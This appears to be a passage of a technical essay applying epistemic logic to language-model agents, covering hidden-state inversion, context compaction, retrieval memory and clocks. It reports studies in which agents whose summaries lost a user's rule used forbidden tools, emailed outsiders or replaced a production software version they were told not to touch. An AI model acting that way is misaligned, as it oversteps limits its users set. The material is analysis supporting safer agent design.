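For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so at 16 bits per component one hidden state holds at most 65,536 bits. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so an arbitrary token takes about 17 bits, and a hidden state can encode fewer than 3,900 of them. There are therefore more prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible hidden states, and some prompts must share a hidden state. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns exact arithmetic. The prompts that share a state may never occur in practice, since nearly all sequences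 of 4,000 tokens are gibberish. But the theorem alone does not show that one vector preserves an agent's context of several hundred thousand tokens.

Training has the same gap. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to every layer but points out that it doesn't cover low-precision updates or clipping (cutting off values above a limit). With finite precision, the parameters lie on a grid, so they have no density for training to preserve. The collision tests are therefore better evidence for models people actually use.

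Von Strauss also works out how much rounding a model can tolerate. Let m be the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two prompts in a set. If rounding moves every vector by less than m/2, no two can meet. Rounding each component to the nearest multiple of δ moves a vector by at most √d·δ/2. It is therefore safe if:

δ < m/√d

Von Strauss rounded the hidden states that several Llama and Qwen models produced for prompts from film reviews and web text. There were no collisions at the original 16-bit precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in models whose weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different network whose hidden states can still be fine-grained, while rounding the hidden states merges them directly.

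The database example depends on a pair of long texts that differ in one early word, "test" or "production". There is less evidence about pairs like this. Von Strauss measured how far the hidden state moves per changed token. For the hardest 1 per cent of pairs, this distance tended to shrink as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) constructs sequences with a repeated final token whose last hidden states get closer as the sequences grow, until the difference is too small for the number format to represent. It also reports measurements of this effect in Gemma 7B. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the information in the hidden states of a small Llama model and finds that at each layer it rises with the length of the text and then levels off. The estimate relies on a learned binary code, so it misses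 differences too fine for the code, but a probe may miss them as well.

### Recovering the text from the vectors

Nikolaou and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. The second depends on the first two tokens, and the first is now known, so the algorithm can find the second token the same way. For T tokens and a vocabulary of v, this takes at most T·v trials, and a search guided by gradients needs far fewer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens with GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from two larger models with 4-bit weights.

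Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2, also using the states at every position. The search adjusts a continuous vector and turns it into a token only at the end. The fastest of its three main settings recovered 35 per cent of 10-token prompts from web pages exactly. The most thorough, which used more optimisation steps and candidate tokens, recovered 97.5 per cent. Most errors involved common function words. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which they compared the two methods.

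A probe reads only one position. In exact arithmetic, the last hidden state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the prompt from that state to future work. They also conclude that if a probe fails, the information was not missing. This follows for a hidden state at the last position if the arithmetic is precise enough to keep the relevant texts distinct. The information may be in a form the probe cannot read, and the model's own later computation may be unable to read it either.

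### Information the model can use

K ignores this difficulty, because a decisive sentence in a text of a million tokens counts as known even if the model would never find it. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, add an operator X for what an agent can compute. They split the local state into an algorithm A and data ℓ. Given a formula and the data, A returns "Yes", "No" or "?", where "?" means that it cannot tell whether the agent knows the formula. Then:

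(R, r, t) ⊨ Xφ if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

The algorithm has to be part of the local state because some correct algorithm always exists. For any particular formula at any particular point, either "always answer Yes" or "always answer No" is correct, but this does not help an agent that does not know which one to use.

An algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when Kφ holds and "No" only when Kφ fails. It is complete if it never returns "?". With a sound algorithm, Xφ implies Kφ. This connects X to Fagin and Halpern's earlier notion of explicit knowledge, which Halpern and Pucella review in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. An agent explicitly knows φ if it is aware of φ and φ is true at every point it considers possible. If being aware of φ means that a sound algorithm returns "Yes" or "No", explicit knowledge and X are the same, because a sound algorithm cannot return "No" when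 Kφ holds and so must return "Yes".

For a language-model agent, the local data ℓ is the text, and the algorithm A is the model together with a way of asking it the question. Halpern, Moses and Vardi compare an expert and a novice at blackjack, who may have the same information but use very different algorithms. Likewise, two models that receive the same text have the same implicit knowledge K but may differ in their algorithmic knowledge X.

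Benchmarks show how large the difference can be. *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) reports results on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find several pieces of information buried in a long text. With eight pieces in a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 77 per cent at 128,000 tokens to 26.3 per cent at a million. In the survey *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4 scores 36.6 per cent on inputs of roughly half a million to a million tokens.

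Newer models do better, but how much better depends on the task. Agentpedia reports Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test made up of questions about a network whose links fill the context. The model scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million when it had to follow links outwards from a starting node. Its score at a million tokens was 97.5 when it only had to find the nodes that link directly to a given one. The current Claude Fable 5.2 also accepts a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but the size of the window does not determine which questions about its contents the model can answer.

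Halpern, Moses and Vardi allow for this by defining completeness relative to a chosen set of formulas and data. An agent that stores one plain sentence about B only has to look it up. If the user instead said that B is a copy of A and, 300,000 tokens later, that every copy of A is for testing, the agent has to combine two sentences. The information is present in both cases, but the GraphWalks scores suggest that combining them is harder.

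A model's answers are not sound either. It may answer "Yes" because the database has a name that sounds like a test copy. Replacing K by X in the company's requirement would therefore let lucky guesses through. A stricter version asks for both:

deletes(x) → K test(x) ∧ X test(x)

K excludes the guess, and X excludes the case where the sentence is in the text but the model cannot find it. Checking X requires asking the model the question, and the answer may change with the wording or the time allowed. Halpern, Moses and Vardi assume that the algorithm finishes within one unit of time and suggest spreading longer computations over successive states. If a model finds the sentence only after a page of reasoning, X test(B) is false when the reasoning starts and may be true when it ends.

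### The same text with slightly different numbers

In the model of Halpern, Moses and Vardi, two points with the same local state always have the same X, since A uses only that state. A language model departs from this whenever the software picks its tokens at random. Even without random choice, the same model can compute slightly different hidden states from the same text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. On common hardware, that order depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together.

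*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested how batch size and number format affect probes. The study trained 768 probes to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews from the hidden states of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It then compared the verdicts of the final-layer probes on each example across settings. At the end of the prompt, where the text was identical, 0.076 per cent of verdicts changed. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, no verdicts changed in 201,960 evaluations.

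Differences grew once the models generated text. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1 per cent of cases, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the pairs of runs had different tokens. Where the tokens matched, 0.12 to 0.15 per cent of verdicts flipped, compared with 12.9 per cent at the twentieth token where they had diverged. Khatri checked the tokens at only four positions, so some of the "matching" texts may have differed in between, which would explain some of the flips among them. The two tasks are also easy, and a probe for something like deception may have more cases close to its threshold.

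These results favour treating two local states as the same when their texts are the same. If the exact vector were the local state, a change in batch size alone could put the agent in a different state. By the clause for K, the agent might then know how many other customers' requests the server was handling. Treating vectors as the same when they are close enough causes another problem, because vector a can be close to b, and b to c, while a and c are too far apart. Indistinguishability would then no longer be an equivalence relation, and an agent could know something without knowing that it knows it. Equality of text avoids both problems, and anyone with a record of the calls can check it. When rounding leads the model to write a different word, the texts and the local states differ from then on.

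"Text" has to cover everything the model receives, including tool descriptions and images. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) describes agents that receive tool results as vectors instead of words. A sequence of n tokens from a vocabulary of v carries at most n·log₂ v bits, while m vectors with d usable components and B distinguishable values per component can carry m·d·log₂ B. With 100 components and 16 values each, one vector could carry 400 bits, compared with about 17 for a token. For such an agent, two points count as the same only if both the words and the stored input vectors match. The number of local states is larger but still finite. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) assumes that a transformer cannot distinguish inputs that differ by less than some ε, and derives from this a finite limit on the number of different outputs that prompts of a given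 length can produce.

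## What truncation, summaries and retrieval remove

An agent has perfect recall if its current local state determines the whole sequence of its earlier ones. When that state is the text of the current call, the agent has perfect recall until the software first rewrites the text. After that, the agent's knowledge depends on how the software changed the text.

### Deleting old text

The simplest rewrite deletes the oldest messages when the conversation gets too long. Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that chat interfaces can use this first-in, first-out method. Tirmazi and colleagues list variants, including an OpenAI setting that keeps the N most recent messages and another that drops messages from the middle. In the database example, a first-in, first-out cut would remove the user's message of step 3 early on. The agent would still know that B is a test copy only if the remaining text showed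 it.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a more selective deletion. By default, once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, the software removes the oldest tool results and keeps the three most recent. It leaves the tool calls in place and replaces each removed result with a placeholder. An agent that looked up B's status at step 12 can therefore see at step 40 that it did so, but not what it found. It can recover the result by repeating the lookup if the tool still works and gives the same answer.

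Deleting whole messages leaves the others intact, but they can still mislead. If a user corrects an earlier mistake, a cut from the middle of the conversation may remove the correction and keep the mistake. Some tools in the survey by Tirmazi and colleagues delete individual tokens that seem to carry little information. If such a tool dropped the word "not" from "B is not a test copy", the remaining words would form a false sentence that nobody wrote.

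### Dropping earlier reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they reply or call a tool, and the provider's rules determine whether later calls include it. Anthropic's rules vary by model generation. According to *Context windows*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5, its API removes reasoning from earlier turns for older Opus and Sonnet models and for the Haiku models of that time, but keeps it by default for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and their successors. *Preserved thinking* covers newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, which can use earlier reasoning if the developer sends it back without changing anything that came before it. If something has changed, the request either fails or goes through without the affected reasoning, depending on a setting.

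Models that drop reasoning keep it through a long series of tool calls, because tool results do not end a turn, and drop it when the user next writes. In the database example, the user writes at step 40 to ask for more disk space, so the agent would lose the previous turn's reasoning just as it has to decide which database to delete.

Reasoning can also disappear temporarily. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so if a developer switches from Fable to Opus mid-conversation, the interface leaves that reasoning out. When the conversation returns to Fable, the reasoning is available again. An agent built this way can lose knowledge and regain it without any new outside input.

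An agent that loses its earlier reasoning but keeps the rest of the text loses no knowledge of B, provided that any of the model's random token choices could occur whatever B's status is. The model produces its reasoning from those choices and the text it has read, so the reasoning cannot exclude any possibility about B that the text leaves open. The agent may have to work out a conclusion again, which affects algorithmic knowledge X but not K. It may also lose track of its own choices, such as a file name it had settled on but not yet written anywhere else.

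Removing reasoning matters more when the software also removes its source. For example, a tool result at step 12 might list B as a test copy, and the model might repeat this in its reasoning. The agent can do without the reasoning while the tool result is there, but once the tool result is gone, the reasoning may be the only text that mentions B's status. Anthropic lets developers clear both kinds of text in the same request. It also advises developers who remove a secret from the history to remove all reasoning written after the secret first appeared, presumably because the model may have repeated it there.

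### Summaries and stored vectors

*Context editing* describes how Anthropic's software kit for developers summarises a conversation. After each reply, the software counts the tokens. If the count exceeds a threshold, 100,000 by default, it adds a message asking the model for a summary, then replaces the entire history with the result. In Anthropic's example, a history of almost 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand. Under the standard instructions, the model should record the task and any constraints on it, the work done so far, discoveries, next steps, and details worth preserving, such as promises to the user. Anthropic considers this method less suitable for tasks that need precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables. The company now generally prefers summarising on its servers, and *Compaction overview* explains how a developer can keep the latest turns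 word for word and summarise only the older ones.

The model then processes the summary as new text. Its hidden states depend only on the tokens in the prompt, so the old text can affect them only through the words of the summary. If two histories lead to the same summary and the rest of the prompt is the same, the model has no information that distinguishes them.

Evicting stored keys and values works differently, because the surviving vectors can keep traces of the evicted tokens. Suppose the word "test" is at position 900 and the name B occurs again at position 1,500. The model computed the vectors at 1,500 while "test" was still there, so they may partly depend on it even after the software evicts position 900. If the server discards these vectors and recomputes them from the surviving tokens, the trace is lost, even though the surviving text is unchanged.

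OpenAI's server-side compaction returns an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next run. The item is part of the local state of an agent that uses it, but a developer cannot read it to check whether it still contains B's status.

### Why a correct summary may not give knowledge

Suppose the summary at step 30 does contain the sentence "B is a test copy", and B is one. The agent may still not know it. By the clause for K, we have to consider every history that could have led to the same text. Let Σ(h) be the set of texts that compaction can produce from a history h. It is a set because the model picks its words partly at random. If the agent's text is now s, then:

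K test(B) holds if and only if B is a test copy in every history h of R with s ∈ Σ(h)

Two histories are enough to show how this can fail:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| User's message at step 3 | "B is, and will remain, a test copy." | "B is in production. C is a test copy." |
| Sentence in the summary | "B is a test copy." | "B is a test copy." |
| Actual status of B | test copy | production |

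In the second history, the model confused B with C while summarising. If the rest of the text is also the same, the agent cannot tell the histories apart, so it does not know in either that B is a test copy. Its information is correct in the first history only because the summary happened to be accurate.

The earlier assumption that the user is always right about databases does not help here. It applied to the user's own message, and the model wrote the sentence in the summary. To restore the agent's knowledge, we need a further assumption about the summariser. For a fact φ whose truth does not change, the requirement is:

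if the agent knows φ in history h, and some text s is in both Σ(h) and Σ(h′), then φ is true in h′

This condition is weaker than perfect recall. A summary may merge histories that differ in many other details, as long as it never merges a history in which the agent knew φ with one in which φ is false.

The condition is still strict, since a single faulty run in R breaks it. Suppose half the databases are test copies, and the summariser labels all of these correctly but mislabels one in a thousand production databases as a test copy. The label "test copy" is then correct about 99.9 per cent of the time. A company might accept that risk, but the label does not give its agent knowledge in the sense of K. An analyst cannot simply leave the faulty runs out of R, because summarisers have made such errors. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer,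 2026) cites earlier research in which summarisers silently dropped facts or turned them into their opposites.

The software can avoid the problem by copying the user's message word for word into a marked place where the model cannot write. The sentence about B then appears there only in runs in which the user sent it, so the assumption about the user applies again. A quotation in the summary lacks this advantage because the model could have misquoted the user.

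### How long a summary has to be

Tirmazi and colleagues model compaction as a game to study how much text an agent must keep to answer a set of possible questions. In the selection game, an adversary fixes a set of items, such as error messages or instructions, and a selector keeps some of them within a size budget. The adversary then chooses a question without seeing which items the selector kept, and the score depends on how well the kept items can be used to answer it. In the generation game, the player may write any message that fits the budget and must later answer from that message alone. Cutting old messages is a form of selection, and Codex's summaries are a form of generation. Both games also have a version in which the items and the question come from a known probability distribution.

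The generation game matches a standard problem in theoretical computer science. Alice has some data, and Bob has a question about it. She sends him one message without knowing the question, and he cannot reply. The length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with a given error rate is the problem's one-way communication complexity. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this length equals the smallest budget for the generation game at the same error rate. In the proof, Alice is the model call that writes the summary, and Bob is the later call that reads it. Any pair of strategies for one problem also works for the other, with the same message length and the same errors, so known results about one-way communication apply to compaction.

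Knowledge in the sense of K corresponds to zero error. If an agent manages N databases and any combination of them may be test copies, there are 2^N possible combinations. To know the status of every database after compaction, the agent needs a different text for each combination, which takes at least N bits. N bits are also enough if the names are available elsewhere. For 1,000 databases, about 60 tokens would be enough in principle, at 17 bits per token. However, ordinary summaries don't use such a code, and a model might not decode it correctly. Tirmazi and colleagues make the same reservation about their theorem. No model can succeed with less than the minimum budget, but a real model may need far more.

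Selection can require more space than generation. Suppose there are n possible items, each taking log₂ n bits to write down. The agent has recorded some of them and must later list exactly those. A generated message can use one bit per possible item to mark whether it was recorded, so n bits are enough. A selector can only keep recorded items. To avoid all errors, it must keep a different subset for each of the 2^n sets the agent might have recorded. There are only 2^n subsets, so it must use every one, including the full set. It can keep the full set only when the agent recorded all n items, and doing so takes n·log₂ n bits. With 1,024 items, generation needs 1,024 bits and selection needs 10,240. The proof covers only the zero-error case, and how large the gap can be in general is still an open question.

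For some questions, even generation saves almost no space. A user may ask whether any of a project's software dependencies is on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could consist of any single package, so to always answer correctly, an agent must retain the exact set of dependencies, which takes about as much space as storing their names.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested a commercial summariser. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and had Anthropic's service compact it. They specified in the instructions that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. They then asked 200 of these questions, half of them about addresses from the list, and repeated the experiment three times with different samples. The error rates were 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 per cent, no better than guessing. With the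 full list still in the context, the error rate was 2 per cent, so the compaction caused the loss.

The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, less than one bit per address. The study compared them with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is in a set. It uses several hash functions to map each item to positions in a row of bits, and sets those bits to 1. An item counts as present if all its bits are 1. A Bloom filter of the same size would make errors on about a third of the questions, and the theoretical minimum is about a quarter. The model's summaries instead described the list in general terms, mentioning fake PayPal pages, botnet addresses and Canadian hockey, with each address to be judged by whether it fitted the description. The test shows that a summary can describe a history quite well and still be useless for a precise question about it, but it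 covers only one service, one model and one kind of question, and newer models may do better.

A Bloom filter also shows how an imperfect memory can provide some knowledge. It never misses an item it has stored, because that item's bits are all 1, but it can wrongly report an item it has not stored if other items have set the same bits. Only a "no" therefore gives the agent knowledge. An agent that must delete only test copies could store every production database in the filter. A "no" for B would then mean that B is not in production. A false "yes" would stop the agent from deleting a test copy, which is less harmful than deleting a production database.

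### What happens to rules

Tirmazi and colleagues note that earlier studies of compaction measured how accurately agents completed their tasks afterwards. Some recent experiments instead test whether an agent still follows the rules it was given. Formally, rules are the same as facts about databases, because the agent must still know at step 40 that someone gave it the rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. In each task, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then did a lot of unrelated work before getting a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's last tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address among the recipients.

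With the full history in context, none of the models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke one in 30 per cent of runs. The rate was 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Each model had only 27 runs per condition, so the differences between models are uncertain, but the overall effect is large.

Chen presents several kinds of evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. In 81 runs with compaction, three other models judged whether the rule had survived in the summary, and Chen took the majority verdict. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it survived and in 40 per cent of the 63 where it did not. One judge was uninformative because it always answered that the rule was gone. A direct test on GLM-5.1 is more convincing. GLM broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when the summary omitted it,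 and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM also followed the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the text was not the cause.

GLM's good result in the main test came from its summaries. It broke the rules in 53 per cent of runs when it worked from a summary written by DeepSeek, while other models rarely broke them when they worked from GLM's summaries. As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78 per cent after four rounds.

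These violation rates can understate how often compaction removes a rule, because an agent that has lost a rule may still obey it by chance or from training. Agents that had never received a rule still acted in line with it in about half of the runs. After compaction, violations rose by only 6 percentage points for rules that a model tends to follow anyway, such as not reading out a customer's social security number, but by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit of $100.

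The rule's position in the prompt greatly affects how often agents break it. In a comparison using three models, Chen gave the agents the same rules in different places. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message (the standing instructions at the start of the prompt), which compaction left unchanged. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. The compaction method mattered for the same reason. Agents broke the rule in 38 per cent of runs when compaction kept only recent text, but in none when it also kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule.

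Chen's remedy is to pin the rules, so that the software puts them back unchanged after every compaction. The pinned rules took about 47 tokens, and none of the seven models broke one. The agents did not become overcautious either, as they carried out 99 per cent of permitted actions, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was in an uncompacted context. Pinning works only for rules that the software can identify and quote, so it doesn't protect an expectation the user never stated.

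*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports the main conclusion and reports a larger effect. Five models worked through four simulated tasks, including a failed software release and a purchase from a supplier. Late in each task, the agent gained access to a tool that would let it do something the user had forbidden. Agents never used the tool when they had the full text or a summary that included the prohibition. When the summary omitted the prohibition, they used it in 87 of 100 runs.

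Ying and colleagues left the prohibitions out on purpose and chose the four tasks because they had produced high failure rates before, so this result does not estimate how often real agents fail. Across all ten tasks in the preceding experiment, the failure rate was 62 per cent. In an earlier set of six tasks, agents with access to a forbidden tool still broke the rule in 9 per cent of runs when the full instructions were in context.

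One of the tasks also shows how a summary can change an instruction. The user asked the agent to prepare a plan for returning to an older version of the software, but not to carry it out, and to wait for the person in charge if a preliminary check failed. The summary left out the prohibition and gave the objective as "recover the production API", which the user had not asked for. The check failed, and the agent replaced the version in use. Restoring the prohibition without changing the objective led the agent to ask the person in charge first. The broader objective may still have made the violation more likely when the prohibition was missing.

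Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how many safety rules survive compaction, using 20 sets of instructions from real agents, Claude Code's compaction prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After one round, 53 per cent of the rules remained, and after five rounds 10 per cent. Later rounds removed a smaller share on average than the first, since keeping 53 per cent each time would have left only 4 per cent. Their own method sorts the text by type before compacting it. It keeps rules in full, shortens background facts and discards old events first, and then a program checks that each rule is still there. This preserved 96 per cent of the rules over five rounds. The remaining risk is mainly in the sorting, because a rule that the classifier mistakes for a background fact loses its protection. For example, "The patient is allergic to penicillin" looks like a fact but works as a rule for anyone who prescribes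 drugs.

### Memory that depends on the question

An agent can save text to a store and search it later instead of keeping everything in the context. The model or the software writes a query, a search program ranks the stored passages by how well they match the query, and the best few enter the context. If the store is treated as part of the environment, as it should be for a requirement about deletions, the agent learns B's status only when the search returns a passage that settles it.

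The agent may therefore fail to recall a fact that it has saved perfectly. *E-mem* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the original conversation in overlapping segments, each assigned to a small language model. A query activates a segment if it resembles the segment's summary or full text, or shares distinctive words with the segment. The segment's model then rereads the original text and reports what is relevant. All the segments remain intact, but those that the query does not activate have no influence on the answer.

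In the database example, an agent about to delete B can easily find the right passage by searching for "B". Finding a good query is harder when the stored passage and the current task have few words in common. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the example of a rule against changing the structure of a production database without a migration file. The rule applies wherever the agent works on a database, but a search about a slow web page may rank it too low to return it. In their tests, the best search method based on a language model found 73 per cent of the applicable rules in its first 50 results. Their own method found all of them because it adds every rule whose topic matches before ranking anything else, but this depends on someone having labelled the rules with the right topics.

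Benchmarks for agent memory usually give the system the question. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on LoCoMo, which has 1,986 questions about long invented conversations, and REALTALK, which has 728 about real ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language-model judge accepted.

| What the model received | LoCoMo | REALTALK |
|---|---|---|
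| The relevant messages, chosen in advance | 81.0 | not tested |
| Results from REMem | 77.5 | 65.3 |
| The entire conversation | 76.7 | 65.1 |
| Results from HippoRAG 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Results from a similarity search (NV-Embed-v2) | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| Results from Graphiti | 52.5 | 35.3 |
| Results from Mem0 | 49.7 | 14.3 |

REMem stores dated summaries of events along with individual facts, and it can search several times before it answers. It did about as well as a model that read the entire conversation, while two other memory systems did much worse. Even when given exactly the right messages, the model got about a fifth of the LoCoMo questions wrong, so part of the difficulty is in using the information. An agent at work must also notice that there is something to ask, which none of these scores measure.

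Saving text raises a similar difficulty, since the agent has to decide what to store before it knows what it will need. Anthropic's software can warn the model before old tool results are removed, so that the model can write the important parts to a file. Like other summaries, these notes give the agent knowledge only under the same condition of reliability. An empty search result is weaker still, because even a search that covers the whole store and cannot miss a match shows only that the agent has saved nothing about B. A similarity search that returns the ten best passages does not show even that, because the note about B may have ranked eleventh.

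## Tokens, model calls and clock time

Compaction can also remove any sign of how long the agent has been working. A summary may list the databases and the user's rules but omit that 30 steps have passed. Some rules, such as a permission that expires, depend directly on the time. Many proofs about knowledge also assume that the agent can tell one moment from the next.

### Synchrony

An agent is synchronous in a system R if the following holds for all points (r, t) and (r′, t′) of R:

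if r_a(t) = r′_a(t′), then t = t′

A synchronous agent always knows the time, because every point it considers possible at time t is also at time t. Halpern and colleagues also mention a weaker definition that requires only that no local state occur at two different times in the same run. An agent that meets only the weaker definition may confuse time 3 of one run with time 5 of another. The two definitions are equivalent for an agent with perfect recall. If no state repeats within a run, the local-state sequence at time t has exactly t + 1 entries, so two points with the same sequence are at the same time.

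Neither synchrony nor perfect recall implies the other. An agent whose state never changes has perfect recall but cannot tell the time. If we add the current time to every state in the earlier two-run system about database B, the agent becomes synchronous but still lacks perfect recall.

In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern gives an example with both properties. Alice tosses two coins, and Bob learns how the first one landed only after she has tossed the second. If Bob's state stayed blank until then, he could not distinguish time 0 from time 1. Halpern therefore gives him the state "tick" at time 1 and adds the result of the first toss at time 2.

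### What "next" has to mean

In a synchronous system, perfect recall reduces to a condition on single steps:

if r_a(t+1) = r′_a(t+1), then r_a(t) = r′_a(t)

Witzel puts synchronous perfect recall in terms of histories. Every history the agent considers possible after an event must extend, by exactly one event, a history it considered possible before. The matching axiom, which Halpern and colleagues call KT2, is:

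K○φ → ○Kφ

If the agent knows that φ will be true at the next moment, then at the next moment it knows φ. To prove this, suppose K○φ is true at (r, t), and take any point the agent cannot distinguish from (r, t+1). By synchrony, that point has the form (r′, t+1). By the condition above, the agent cannot distinguish (r′, t) from (r, t), so ○φ is true at (r′, t) and therefore φ is true at (r′, t+1).

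KT1 covers only facts that stay true, whereas KT2 also covers temporary ones. Under KT2, if an agent knows at 1:59 that a backup will be running at 2:00, it knows at 2:00 that the backup is running, even if the backup ends a minute later.

Witzel's equivalent form uses possibility instead of knowledge:

◊Lp → L◊p

Here ◊p means that some next event can make p true, and Lp means that the agent considers p possible. If some next event would leave the agent considering p possible, the agent must already consider it possible that some next event makes p true.

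KT2 can fail if either assumption is dropped. For the agent whose state never changes, let φ be "at least one tick has passed". At time 0 the agent knows that φ will be true at the next moment, because that holds whatever the time is. At time 1 it still considers time 0 possible, so it does not know φ. The agent in the two-run system has a clock but still violates KT2, because by time 1 it has forgotten B's status.

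Witzel remarks that KT2 implies that the mere ticking of the clock affects the agent's mental state. For the axiom to hold, "next" must therefore refer to a tick that changes the agent's state. Seconds pass without changing a language-model agent's text while it waits for a tool, but every new token changes the text.

### Four clocks

An agent's history offers several ways to count time:

| Clock | One tick | What the text shows after compaction |
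|---|---|---|
| Token position | one more token in the context | the length of the new context |
| Model call | one request to the model | the number of calls only if something records it |
| Tool event | one tool request or result | the number of events only if something records it |
| Wall clock | one second, for example | the time only if there is a timestamp |

To compare these clocks, number the tokens over the whole run, without starting again after a compaction. Let s_r(k) be the number at which call k of run r begins. Token n then belongs to call k if:

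s_r(k) ≤ n < s_r(k+1)

A token's number determines its call, but the call does not determine the token. The boundaries also differ between runs, because one reply may have 20 tokens and another 2,000. To turn a run measured in tokens into a run measured in calls, keep only the global states at s_r(0), s_r(1), s_r(2) and so on. The operator ○ then changes its meaning:

- With tokens, ○φ is true at n if φ is true at n + 1.
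- With calls, ○φ is true at the start of call k if φ is true at s_r(k+1).

At the start of the storage agent's last call before compaction, the truth of ○K test(B) depends on what "next" means. The sentence about B is still in the context one token later, so the formula is true if "next" means the next token. It is false if "next" means the next call, because that call starts from a summary that omits B's status. On either reading, the agent knows that B will still be a test copy at the next moment, so KT2 fails at this point if we count calls. If we count tokens, KT2 fails only later, when the software replaces the text.

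The choice of which moments count as time can also change whether an "always" statement is true. Suppose a separate program deletes the old backup and writes a new one 20 seconds later, and no model call ever starts during that gap. "There is always a backup" is then true if time consists only of the starts of calls, but false by the wall clock. The choice can even affect what the agent knows at the start of a call. If the system contains only the starts of calls, a backup exists at every point, so the agent knows that there is one. If the system includes every second, the text stays the same for the first few seconds of a call while the model reads it. If the backup can disappear in those seconds, the agent can have the same text with or without a backup, so it does not know at the start of the call that one exists.

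### The same text at steps 31 and 57

Within one append-only context, token position works as a clock. Every new token makes the text longer, so the full text cannot be the same at two positions. But if compaction shrinks a context from 180,000 tokens to 5,000, the agent reaches position 5,001 a second time. Position then measures the length of the current text and is a poor guide to how much work came before it.

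Suppose the software compacts the storage agent's context after step 30 and again after step 56, and both summaries read:

"All volumes checked. None is over 80 per cent full. The user allows the deletion of test copies until step 50. Continue checking."

If the standing instructions are also the same, the model receives identical text at steps 31 and 57. If this text occurs nowhere else in R, the agent knows that it is at step 31 or step 57, but not which. The permission is in force at step 31 but has expired by step 57, so the agent does not know at either step that it may delete a test copy, even though the summary's account of the permission is correct at step 31.

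The agent also lacks perfect recall, because its past at step 57 includes states it had not yet reached at step 31. The model computes its reply from the text, so the agent is equally likely to delete a database at both steps, apart from small numerical differences.

### What counters and timestamps restore

Software can prevent this confusion by writing the step number into every prompt. If the number is always right, the texts at steps 31 and 57 differ, and the agent is synchronous with respect to model calls. The software should do the counting, since a model that copies the number from one summary to the next may make a mistake. A counter doesn't restore perfect recall, because at step 57 the agent knows that 56 steps came before but may not know what happened in them.

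A timestamp gives the wall-clock time when the software adds it, and goes out of date while the model writes. In one run reported in *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to work on a question for 75 seconds. The model thought for ten minutes before it first checked a clock, and answered after 15 minutes. *ChronoState* (2026) considers supplying the elapsed time through a hidden numerical input instead of the prompt. The local state of an agent built this way has to include that number as well as the text.

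Timestamps before and after a tool call also don't show what happened in between. An agent that starts a test at 12:00 and receives the result at 12:10 may learn that the disk filled up, but not whether it did so before or after another program saved its data. The tool has to report the order of events if the agent needs it.

Agents that work in parallel need a common clock, because step 31 of one may coincide with step 12 of another. Wall-clock timestamps provide one if the machines' clocks agree. Even then, an agent that knows the exact time may not know what another agent has done since last sending a message.

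The world can also change between an observation and an action. Suppose the agent reads at 12:00 that nobody is using a volume, and deletes the volume at 12:05. From the two timestamps alone, it knows only that the volume was free five minutes ago. It knows that the volume is still free only if nobody starts using it within those five minutes in any run in R, which a lock that keeps other users out can guarantee.

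### Tests of time awareness

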